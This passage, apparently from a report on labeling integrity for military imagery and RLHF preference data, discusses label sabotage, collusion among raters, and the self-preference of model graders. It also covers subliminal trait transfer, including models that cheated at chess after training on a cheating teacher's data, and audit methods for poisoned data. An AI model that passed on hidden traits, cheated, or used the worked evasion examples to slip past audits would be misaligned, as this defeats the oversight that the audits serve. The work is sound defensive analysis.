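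A manager would be more likely to catch a saboteur if the gold items included the objects a saboteur would care about, such as pickups from the valley. Preferences are harder to test this way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that honest raters differ and that there is no true label to compare them with. A manager can still use comparisons in which one answer is plainly bad, but those show only whether raters are paying attention.

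### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Agreement statistics measure how consistently people label, after allowing for the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which compares two labelers, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two labelers each mark five of 100 pickups as military, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90, but chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore −0.05, a sign that the labelers have no common idea of what a military pickup looks like. If each had marked half the pickups as military, 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

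Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among labelers as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of labelers, even when some skip items. Nassar and colleagues adapted it to boxes drawn on images, and they treat 0.67 as good and 0.8 as very good. Agreement among four professionals was 0.881 on surveillance video but only 0.575 on drone images. On a few of the same drone images, crowd workers scored between 0.09 and 0.37, and the "expert" workers scored slightly lower than the "experienced" ones.

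Agreement on preferences is often low until someone cleans the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for one dataset with four raters per comparison. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had Scale AI collect three to five ratings for each pair of answers. The raw kappa was 0.489. The NVIDIA researchers then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding another 22 percent of pairs, whose average rating showed no preference, raised it to 0.878. The researchers had removed most of the disagreement before calculating that final figure, and a reward model trained on the remaining data learns little from the questions that divided people.

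High agreement also doesn't prove that labels are right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two adversaries who always answer a yes-or-no question wrongly agree perfectly, so a buyer who relied on kappa alone would rate them as ideal labelers.

### Estimating labels and error rates together

Majority voting gives a careless labeler the same weight as an expert. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to weight people by their reliability without knowing the correct answers. They were interested in errors in patients' records, but the method now has many uses in labeling. It usually starts with the majority's labels and then alternates between two steps:

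1. **Estimate the error rates.** Treat the current labels as true and count how often each labeler calls a military pickup civilian, and a civilian one military.
2. **Estimate the labels.** For each pickup, use those rates to calculate the probability that it is military, given who labeled it and what they chose.

The new probabilities give better error rates, which give better probabilities, and the software repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing.

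An example from Passonneau and Carpenter, put here in terms of pickups, shows how the second step can overrule a majority. Suppose 20 percent of pickups are military. Two labelers call a pickup military, and a third calls it civilian. The first two correctly recognize 75 and 65 percent of military pickups, but they also call 40 and 30 percent of civilian ones military. The third misses only 10 percent of military pickups and gets 80 percent of civilian ones right. The two possibilities have these relative weights:

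- military: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- civilian: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing the first by the sum of both gives an 11 percent chance that the pickup is military, despite the two votes for it.

The method handles some dishonest labelers well. A labeler who always gives the wrong answer to a two-way question is as informative as one who is always right, because the model learns to reverse the answers. But Passonneau and Carpenter note that if too many labelers are adversarial, the model can't distinguish correct labels from false ones.

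A selective saboteur is a more serious problem, because the model assumes that each labeler's error rates are the same for every item. Suppose a saboteur labels honestly nearly all the time and has an estimated accuracy of 99 percent, while two honest colleagues have 90 percent. Military and civilian pickups are equally common. If the saboteur labels a civilian pickup as military and both colleagues label it correctly, the weights are 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 for military and 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 for civilian. The software then gives a 55 percent chance that the pickup is military, whereas a simple majority vote would have labeled it civilian. Estimating error rates separately for each region would help, if there were enough labels in each.

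### Why labelers make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that honest errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of each labeler's 10 percent error falls on the same items, perhaps because a rule is wrong, while the other half is independent. The majority of three is then wrong on 5.8 percent of items instead of 2.8, and adding more labelers can't bring the error below 5 percent. Agreement between any two labelers still rises from 82 to 91 percent, which makes the data look more reliable.

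He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured the effect in people. They asked medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to judge whether lung scans showed cancer. The trainees had all heard the same lecture and learned from the same instructor's videos. Working alone, those without AI assistance were right 67.8 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right 75.6 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 70.5 percent. Adding two more opinions therefore raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points instead of 7.8. These were novices judging 30 scans, ten of which the researchers chose for their difficulty, so experienced image analysts might do better.

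Labelers have several reasons to make the same mistakes:

- They follow the same instructions, and an error in those passes every check that uses them.
- They work for the same employer. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters managed by Scale AI gave stronger judgments than those at another vendor, Translated. The researchers suspect that Scale may have trained its raters to do so, though the two vendors also had different material.
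- They work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that these could bias preference labels systematically, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.
- They use the same tools. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites a study in which up to 40 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat at summarizing text. Three people who paste in the same model's answer supply one opinion.
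- They talk to each other. A shared chat room like the one for InstructGPT's labelers spreads a good answer quickly and a bad one just as quickly.

Some images are also simply hard, and everyone misses the same truck under the same tree.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much this costs. If the correlation between voters is γ, then *n* of them are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, three labelers are worth two, and no number of them is worth more than four. Language models used as judges do particularly badly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine of them were worth about 2.2.

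A company can reduce the correlation between labelers' errors by drawing the labelers from different employers, training them separately and keeping them from discussing items before they answer. But if they all get the same written rule, they will still repeat any errors in it.

### When most raters are dishonest

A majority vote fails if most raters are dishonest, but a manager who judges some items personally can still recover good data. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves this under fairly weak assumptions. Some known minimum share of the raters must be reliable, meaning they err independently and roughly agree with the manager about which items are better. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

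The method relies on reliable raters giving similar ratings. If at least a quarter of raters are reliable, they form a cluster of at least that size, and at most four separate clusters can be that large. After everyone else has finished, the manager rates some random items and picks the cluster that matches best. These trusted ratings are essential when reliable raters are a minority, because dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern with the good and bad items rearranged, and no one could tell from the data alone which pattern was real.

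Let α be the share of reliable raters, β the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the acceptable average loss of quality. The manager's work is proportional to ln(1/αβε) / (βε²), and each rater's to 1 / (βα³ε⁴). Neither workload grows with the dataset if the number of raters grows with the dataset.

If a quarter of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items, and a loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is acceptable, the formula gives about 880 ratings for the manager, which looks feasible, but 1.28 million for each rater, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the second number is probably higher than necessary, but as it stands the proof gives no guarantee for a set of 100,000 items.

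The guarantee also covers only average quality. A loss of 0.01 across 50,000 accepted items would allow 500 completely worthless ones, and all 500 could concern the same valley. The proof does support using the few trusted judgments available to decide which raters to believe.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, looked for dishonest groups by examining which labelers agree with each other. Their research, which the US Army partly funded, assumes that honest labelers follow the Dawid-Skene model. The software splits the labelers into two groups, and its users can tell which group is honest if they have one labeler they trust or assume that most labelers are honest. The method needs more honest labelers than the square of the number of classes. Labeling items as "military or civilian" therefore takes at least five honest labelers, but the 38 classes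 on Project Maven's first list would take at least 1,445, nearly ten times Enabled Intelligence's whole staff.

Finding a group without any clue to its membership is harder. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), which deals with reviewers of scientific papers, notes that nobody can check every possible subset of a large pool; 100 people have about 10³⁰. It suggests looking first at people who share interests or institutions, since colluders need some connection. This might work for a crowd platform, but it would narrow the search much less at a contractor where everyone shares an office.

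Raters may also exaggerate their real preferences without wanting to damage the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such rater can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. It also proves that if a method never rewards any of *k* raters for misreporting, its worst-case result is at least *k* times worse than the best possible one.

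Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median. Suppose four raters give caution weights of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.2, and a fifth falsely reports −20. The average is about −3.2, but the median is still 1. The protection is approximate, requires every rater to judge enough varied comparisons, and relies on a simplified mathematical model of preferences. It also wouldn't help much if raters were evenly split, because a few dishonest ones could move the median from one side to the other.

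### Dissent or sabotage?

All these methods treat disagreement as a warning sign, and often it is. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which eight people labeled each Reddit post. The researchers removed workers who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25 percent of the time. They called these workers malicious, but their inspection suggested that the workers just hadn't read the posts. All of them had met a required 98 percent approval rating, a measure the researchers consider unreliable because many customers are afraid to reject bad work.

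The same kind of filter would remove a labeler who recognizes farm workers in the back of a pickup while everyone else follows the rule and marks the truck as military. That labeler's votes look the same as those of someone trying to hide military vehicles.

Nassar's team ran into a milder form of this problem. One of the four professionals disagreed most with the others, and removing that person raised alpha on the drone images from 0.575 to about 0.65. A detector trained without the dissenter's labels made far fewer classification errors than detectors trained with them. But the researchers had taken the test labels from the other three professionals, so the test favored their way of labeling. Against the dataset's original labels, the detector trained without the dissenter had the lowest overall score of the four detectors. Those labels were also flawed, for example by omitting parked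 bicycles, so it is impossible to tell whether the dissenter was careless or more thorough.

Removing raters can change the results a lot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether an answer was harmful. Inconsistent raters may well deserve less weight, but whoever sets the threshold for excluding them has a lot of influence over what the model learns.

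Keeping only the most similar ratings can even help a dishonest group. Suppose three honest raters score a pair of answers −2, −1 and 2, where positive numbers favor the second answer, and two colluding raters both score it 3. The honest ratings average slightly below zero, and all five average 1. The filter keeps the three most similar scores, 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.7. It discards two honest ratings and records a strong preference for the second answer, which only one of the three honest raters favored.

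A manager can learn more by asking labelers for their reasons. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to explain their choices in writing. If someone labeling an image writes "these are farm workers with hoes," another person can check that claim against the image. A saboteur can invent reasons too, but has to do so for each false label. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) recommends an "uncertain" label so that people don't have to guess. That label also separates honest doubt from confident disagreement.

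The manager should then give a sample of the disputed items to someone who hasn't seen the votes and has another source of information. If the dissenter was right about the farm workers, the rule needs to change, and so do the labels everyone else agreed on.

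## What changes when software does the labeling?

Software can suggest labels for people to correct, grade chatbot answers against written criteria, or write the training data itself. In each case, fewer people influence more labels. Software is easier to test than the labelers it replaces, but that helps only if someone independent tests it.

### Software suggests and a person corrects

Suppose a detector draws a box around each pickup truck and proposes "civilian" or "military", and a labeler accepts or changes the proposal. The labeler still makes the final decision, but whoever chose or trained the detector now decides the label whenever the labeler is unsure or isn't paying attention.

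*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people correct an AI's suggestions. In the study, 2,784 crowd workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. The workers caught 82 percent of the errors in which digits were wrong, about 77 percent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, and only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the rules to notice. Telling a military truck from a civilian one often depends on a rule too.

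Having several people check the same suggestion can make this worse. Suppose three reviewers work independently and the majority decides. If each catches 82 percent of wrong digits, the majority catches 91 percent. If each catches 31 percent of rule errors, the majority catches only 23 percent, fewer than one reviewer would. Agreement between the reviewers wouldn't reveal the problem. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic after software had labeled the items first.

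Workers rejected fewer AI suggestions when they had to type in the right figure for each one they rejected. A bonus for accuracy made no real difference, but people who were skeptical of AI overlooked fewer errors. A contractor might therefore gain more from choosing skeptical reviewers and making rejection as easy as acceptance than from paying bonuses.

How closely people follow suggestions varies a lot between tasks. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which people followed severely biased recommendations about 90 percent of the time. The video labelers in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) accepted only 24 percent of the suggested segments unchanged, but they never deleted one, so they may have adjusted the segments without asking whether each belonged there.

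Proposed classes may have little effect on how people label ordinary vehicles. Penquitt and colleagues compared the classes people chose with and without a proposed class. People leaned toward the proposal for some everyday objects, such as kitchen items, but little or not at all in the street scenes of KITTI. But cars and pedestrians are easy to tell apart, so this is only weak evidence that the effect would be small for trucks seen from above.

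An agency can also easily overestimate how much the suggestions help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays with and without a deliberately imperfect classifier. Scored against the X-rays' public labels, the students improved from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with the classifier's help. But the classifier had learned from the same collection's labels. On the 27 images that an independent panel could clearly grade, the students improved only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which could be chance. The panel's members often disagreed, so their grades aren't certain to be right either. Still, an agency that wants to know whether suggestions help should score the results against labels that the software didn't learn from.

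### Seekr's agents at Enabled Intelligence

In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence, which holds NGA's Sequoia contract, took on the AI company Seekr as a subcontractor. According to the announcement in Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts*, Seekr will build AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence) for labeling and quality assurance. Edwards reports that the work covers NGA programs and others across the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. In *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026), Seekr describes the division of labor as "Agents advise, analysts decide" and promises to keep Enabled Intelligence's 95 percent accuracy standard.

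The Air Force also wants contractors to help it use AI to tag data for its Advanced Battle Management System. Col. John Ohlund described the opportunities in July, as Host (2026) reported in *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*.

The 95 percent standard allows up to 50,000 wrong labels in a million, but which objects are mislabeled matters more than how many. If a delivery of a million labels included 50,000 pickups, software could mislabel every pickup and still meet the standard. If it mislabeled only the 2,000 pickups with people in the back, it would be 99.8 percent accurate. A single model can easily make the same mistake on every truck of one kind, while a hundred people are unlikely to do so unless instructed to.

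Seekr makes much the same criticism of general-purpose automated labeling, which it says can look accurate overall while getting worse on the class a customer cares about. NGA would therefore need accuracy figures for each class and area, and would need to know which kinds of error they count. A check for wrong classes alone would have found almost no errors in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. In Penquitt's results, only 0.1 percent of its original labels had the wrong class, but the labelers had missed about 11 percent of the visible objects.

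**Using the same software to label and to check removes most of the value of the check.** Suppose software mislabels 50,000 items in a million, and a checker normally catches 90 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 5,000 wrong labels get through. If the checker shares half of the labeling software's mistakes, it misses those 25,000 and 2,500 of the rest, so 27,500 get through. If both are the same model applying the same criteria, nearly all 50,000 could get through.

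Seekr describes each of its agents as trained for one specific task, so its labeling and quality-assurance agents may well be different models. But Seekr builds both, so both could have the same wrong idea of what a military truck looks like. *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, under a separate deal in July, Enabled Intelligence's labels feed Seekr's own models. If Seekr builds its labeling agents on those models, the agents will have learned from Enabled Intelligence's old labels, including the mistakes, before they help check its new ones.

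Enabled Intelligence's analysts are supposed to catch the agents' mistakes, and Seekr says ambiguous cases get priority for human review. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it assumes the software's wrong labels will have low confidence scores. A model that has learned to associate people in a pickup with fighters would label farm workers in a pickup "military" with high confidence, and an analyst might never review that label. Whoever sets the confidence threshold decides which labels people check. Seekr also expects agencies to spend less on redundant labeling, which would remove another chance for a person to notice the error.

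### A model grades the answers

A language model developer can replace many of its raters with a model that scores answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. For the officer's question about which house to strike, one criterion might be that the answer "refers the officer to the people who approve targets". The grading model marks each criterion as met or not, and the developer uses the scores in training as it would use a reward model's.

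Whoever writes the rubric now has most of the power the raters had. A rubric works much like labeling instructions. People sometimes ignore a bad instruction, as some crowd workers in Parmar's study ignored the examples, but software tends to apply a bad criterion to every answer. Whoever chooses the grading model also has influence, because models interpret the same criterion differently and many favor their own writing.

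*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models on criteria that a simple program could verify, such as a ban on commas. When an answer failed a criterion, the model grading it could be more than 50 percent more likely to pass it if that model had written it. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overrate its own work as that of unrelated models, though it was also the most accurate grader, at 97 percent. A vote of five models from different developers reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

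Criteria that call for judgment are a bigger concern for dispositions. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias changed models' scores on a test of medical advice by up to 10 points. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. Judging when a model should refer an officer to a superior seems closer to judging an emergency referral than to checking for commas.

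A model grading answers can favor its own even when it isn't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer more favorably than the other models did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8 percent. Seven of the eight still favored themselves when the researchers removed the rubric. The models favored others from the same family about as much as themselves, so a developer that uses its current assistant to grade its next one may reward the new one for resembling the old, which could carry over an unwanted disposition without anyone intending it.

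A larger panel of AI graders helps less than its size suggests because the graders often make the same mistakes. Language models that answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A buyer who picks graders only for their accuracy could therefore end up with graders that make the same mistakes.

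Reading models' internal signals instead of their answers doesn't make their errors independent either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of models that judged the same claims. Using the internal signals lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, but this was because the signals were more accurate than the answers. The signals' errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

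### A model writes the data

A model can also write both the requests and the answers, with people reading at most a sample. The model's maker and whoever writes its prompt then have the power that human writers had. Reading the data may not reveal what a model will learn from it.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, in an experiment that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instructed a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers, discarding any output that contained anything else. Training a second model on the numbers made it more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal, although a reviewer who read all the training data would have found no mention of them.

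Models can also pass on more consequential behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on unrelated data from a model that cheated at chess. The newly trained models tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model and weakened when they changed the system prompt. With a changed prompt, one model's rate of naming wolves fell from 50 percent to between 13 and 20 percent, not far above the original 9 percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two different model families.

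Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without LoRA and between different models, though it was much weaker in the latter case. Among the trained models that favored the chosen animal more than any comparison model did, the median increase in the chance of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points in one family and 9.6 in another when teacher and student had started as the same model. It was 2.5 points when teacher and student came from different families. These models were tiny by current standards, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial model.

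The effect also reaches images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took a model that handles both text and pictures and trained it only on numbers from a teacher model. It then represented unrelated pictures as slightly closer to whatever the teacher had been told to think about, even when the teacher had been told to hate it. The researchers didn't test whether this would make a detector report objects that aren't there. In nearly every model they trained, they could identify the trait from changes in the model's internal numbers, which is a possible defense.

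The risk of passing on hidden traits is therefore highest when a developer uses a model to write training data for a copy or close relative of that model. A model from another family would probably pass on fewer, but using one would add another company whose choices affect the result.

### Labelers who use chatbots on their own

Some labelers hand their work to software without telling anyone. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, though they had only 46 summaries to go on.

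By the summer of 2025, suspected use of language models by crowd workers varied widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey with open-ended questions and suspected under 10 percent of participants on Prolific of using a language model, compared with over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people, all with approval ratings above 98 percent. They couldn't confirm their suspicions, and they counted people who may only have used a model to polish their grammar. Asking participants not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, while disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers.

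Many buyers may not notice when a labeler uses a chatbot to do the work. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written text said they had seen machine-written responses. When a labeler uses a chatbot, the chatbot's maker has some of the labeler's power, and the contractor doesn't know which chatbot it was. This is probably a bigger problem among the freelancers who rate commercial models than among Enabled Intelligence's staff, who work in the company's own offices.

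### Testing a software labeler

Software can label the same image repeatedly without being influenced by having seen it before, which a person cannot do. Pombal and colleagues could compare 12 graders because every model could judge identical items under identical conditions. A contractor can save the exact version of a labeling model, run each update on the same 1,000 images of pickups, and list the labels that changed. The contractor can also reword one line of a rubric and measure the effect before adding any of the new labels to a training set.

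Using software to label makes concentrated errors much easier to find. A manager can slip only a limited number of gold items into one person's work, but software can label every test image from the valley overnight. The only limit is how many correct answers someone has prepared. If someone discovers the mistake about farm workers, the contractor can relabel all 2,000 pickups in minutes. With human labelers, it would have to pay for the work again.

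Seekr says each decision its agents make will leave a record of the data and criteria behind it. That would be an improvement on a label that shows only who applied it. But a model's written explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so a record of its version and criteria is probably more useful than the explanation.

To check past labels by rerunning the software, the contractor must keep the version that produced them, which it can't do if an outside company hosts the model and later changes or retires it. The contractor also needs correct answers from another source, because rerunning the software only repeats a consistent mistake. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) likewise warns that evaluating machine-made survey answers becomes circular once people are removed from the evaluation.

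### Does the insider problem shrink or move?

The risk mostly moves from the labelers to the people who control the labeling software. Someone who has a grudge, is using a stolen account or is just tired can do less harm if software produces most of the labels. But a person who edits the prompt, chooses the model or replaces one version with another can change a million labels at once. These people don't look like labelers to a security office, and some work for subcontractors. The maker of the underlying model may not even know that its software is labeling military images, much as the crowd workers of 2017 didn't know their labels were for Maven.

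This could still be a good trade for NGA. A contractor can vet six people far more thoroughly than 100, and software can log every change they make. The advantage largely disappears if the same six people also write the tests.

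## What can an audit of the finished data find?

Before training a model, a customer can check the finished dataset, whatever went wrong while people were labeling it. The simplest audit is to draw items at random and have a knowledgeable person judge each one. If a share *p* of the items is bad and the auditor recognizes a bad item with probability *d*, then *n* random checks find at least one with probability

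1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

Suppose 250 of 100,000 preference comparisons are bad.

| How often the auditor recognizes a bad item | Chance of finding at least one in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 92% | 920 |
| Half the time | 71% | about 1,840 |
| One time in ten | 22% | about 9,210 |

In the last row, an auditor who read the entire dataset would find about 25 of the 250 and approve the other 225. Failing to recognize them is therefore a bigger problem than sampling too little of the data.

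Finding a bad item also doesn't prove sabotage. If honest labelers had made mistakes on another 5 percent of the items, 1,000 checks would turn up about 50 honest mistakes and two or three planted ones. An auditor who recognized all of them as errors would probably still conclude that the data was of normal quality.

### Why bad preferences are hard to recognize

An auditor may disagree with a rater who preferred a report without a caveat, but many honest raters might disagree about that choice too. In experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the planted answers closely resembled the ones people had originally preferred, both in meaning and in wording. Asking the rater to judge the pair again may not help. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot, so an honest rater may also give a different answer the second time.

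Software hasn't solved this problem. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested ways to find corrupted preference pairs in data for image generators. Detectors that used the reward model's scores caught at most 8.6 percent of the corrupted pairs when set to flag 5 percent of the good ones. Flagging pairs at random at the same rate would have caught 5 percent of the corrupted ones.

Results for instruction data are similar. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 bad examples with 5,040 good ones and tried several filters, including a language model that judged each example. Most versions of the filters found none of the bad examples, and the best one missed more than half.

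Detection works much better for some other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters pictures paired with text, caught an average of 98.4 percent of the bad items in 19 corrupted datasets, while older methods averaged between 7 and 47 percent. This may be partly because software can compare a picture with its text but has nothing similar to compare an opinion with. TraceGuard also flagged 5.4 percent of the good items. At those rates, it would catch 246 of the 250 bad items in a set of 100,000 but also flag about 5,400 good ones. Discarding everything flagged might remove many pictures of the rare vehicles that are most important for the model to learn.

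Many filters compare the data with a small set of trusted examples, so whoever assembles that set has a lot of power over the result. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such defenses, all of which stopped working well when less than 1 percent of the trusted set was bad. One bad image among 100 made one of them perform worse than chance. A customer should therefore have its own people assemble the trusted set, without help from the contractor it is checking. SAGE's own method also learns from known bad examples, so an agency has a reason to save the errors that its inspections and investigations find.

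### Checking each labeler's record

An auditor can learn more by looking at all of one person's labels together. The auditor first groups similar items, such as all the pickups from one valley. Within each group, the auditor counts how often each labeler chose "military" and looks for anyone whose count differs from the others' by more than chance would explain. Someone who hasn't seen the labels then relabels a sample of that labeler's items.

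Suppose 20 people share the valley's 1,250 pickups at random, about 62 each, and honest labelers mark 5 percent of them as military, or about three each. A saboteur who marks all 62 stands out, but one who adds only five false labels has about eight. The chance that at least one of the 19 honest labelers reaches eight by luck is one in five, so a count of eight is weak evidence of sabotage.

More data from the same person makes sabotage easier to detect. If the cautious saboteur does the same thing in five valleys, the total is about 40, while honest colleagues average 15 or 16, and luck would almost never produce such a difference. A saboteur could avoid detection by switching accounts, which is another reason for vendors to verify who is using each one.

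This audit is cheap because the labels already exist, but it only works if several people labeled similar items. If one person labeled the whole valley, the auditors have nobody to compare that person with.

Developers have sometimes accepted labelers who disagree with each other. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic banned a few people who provided very poor data for its 2022 work, but didn't otherwise filter workers by agreement. It hoped that varied judgments from many people would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. If a labeler's record is unusual, there is therefore good reason to recheck their labels before deciding whether to delete them.

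### Looking where mistakes matter most

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern whether a model should report its doubts to a superior, and all 250 bad ones are among them. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons would include only about 20 on this subject.

If the auditor instead spends 200 checks on those 2,000 comparisons, the chance of finding at least one bad item is about 92 percent, even if the auditor recognizes only one in ten bad items. Sampling the whole dataset would take 1,000 checks and perfect recognition to reach the same chance. The other 800 checks can go to other subjects.

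The auditor has to guess which subjects someone might corrupt. The customer can guess best, because it knows which mistakes could get people killed. It shouldn't tell the contractor which subjects it has chosen, since a dishonest quality lead could then corrupt something else. It should also keep some checks random in case it guesses wrong.

### Retraining without one vendor's data

An auditor who can't recognize bad items may still detect their effect by comparing models. The auditor trains one model on all the data and another without one vendor's contribution, gives both the same requests or images, and looks for differences in their behavior. A third model, trained without a random portion of the same size, shows how much of the difference comes from having less data.

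The closest published evidence comes from Baumgärtner's team, which trained reward models with and without the planted comparisons. On one dataset, both kinds of model scored 71.8 percent on ordinary comparisons, so a standard accuracy test would not have told them apart. When the researchers paired a planted answer with the one people had originally preferred, the clean models chose the planted answer 22 percent of the time on average and the corrupted models 88 percent. But the researchers knew which companies and groups to ask about, and an auditor who asked only about recipes would have missed the difference.

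A difference between vendors may also have an innocent cause. In one NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI's raters gave stronger judgments than Translated's, and nobody suspected sabotage. But if all the vendors followed the same bad instruction, leaving out one vendor's data would change very little.

With four vendors, this audit takes at least five training runs, plus the comparison runs that leave out random portions of the data. That is affordable for a small detector or reward model, but extremely expensive for a full commercial assistant, where only the developer could do it. NGA's Sequoia labels come through a single contractor, so NGA could instead leave out the work of one partner or team, provided the records show who produced what.

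AI agents can do some of this comparing. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), agents looked for customers who misused a company's training service to make a model harmful. They examined each training dataset and the model before and after training on it. The agents caught about 50 percent of the harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers say the cost needs to come down. A few bad items in an otherwise honest delivery would probably be harder to detect than these attacks.

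### Tracing behavior back to training items

Sometimes the first sign of trouble is the finished model's behavior, such as a series of false alarms in one valley. Training data attribution looks for the training items that caused that behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Verbatim attribution searches the training data for text that the model has repeated almost word for word. Gradient-based attribution estimates how strongly each item influenced the model, even if the model never repeats it. The gradient-based kind is more useful for labels, because a bad preference label changes the model's outputs without adding text that the model could repeat.

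A common gradient-based method uses influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one training item counted slightly more. The auditor needs a small set of trusted examples, and the influence of item *i* on the model's error on that set is

−*g*ₜ · *H*⁻¹ · *g*ᵢ.

Here *g*ᵢ describes how the error on item *i* changes as the model's internal numbers change, and *g*ₜ does the same for the trusted set. *H*⁻¹ corrects for how sensitive the training error is to each change. A positive result means giving the item more weight would make the model do worse on the trusted examples. The auditor ranks the items by this result and has people inspect those at the top.

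Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on preference data from Anthropic. They flipped some labels to favor long answers and, in a separate test, flattering ones. Given one flipped and one normal label, the method rated the flipped one more suspicious about 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery. Guessing would give 50 percent, and most other methods in the study scored about 60.

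The team then applied the method to the original dataset, without any planted errors. People who inspected the 100 most suspicious comparisons judged that 47 had the wrong label, compared with 13 in a random 100. An auditor using the ranking would therefore find errors more than three times as fast as with random checks. But 38 of the suspicious labels were correct and 15 were ties, so the auditor would still need to inspect each one.

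The computation is modest. Processing 100,000 comparisons for a reward model with 8 billion parameters took about 11 hours. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted examples from a different dataset, the 80 percent fell to 62 percent.

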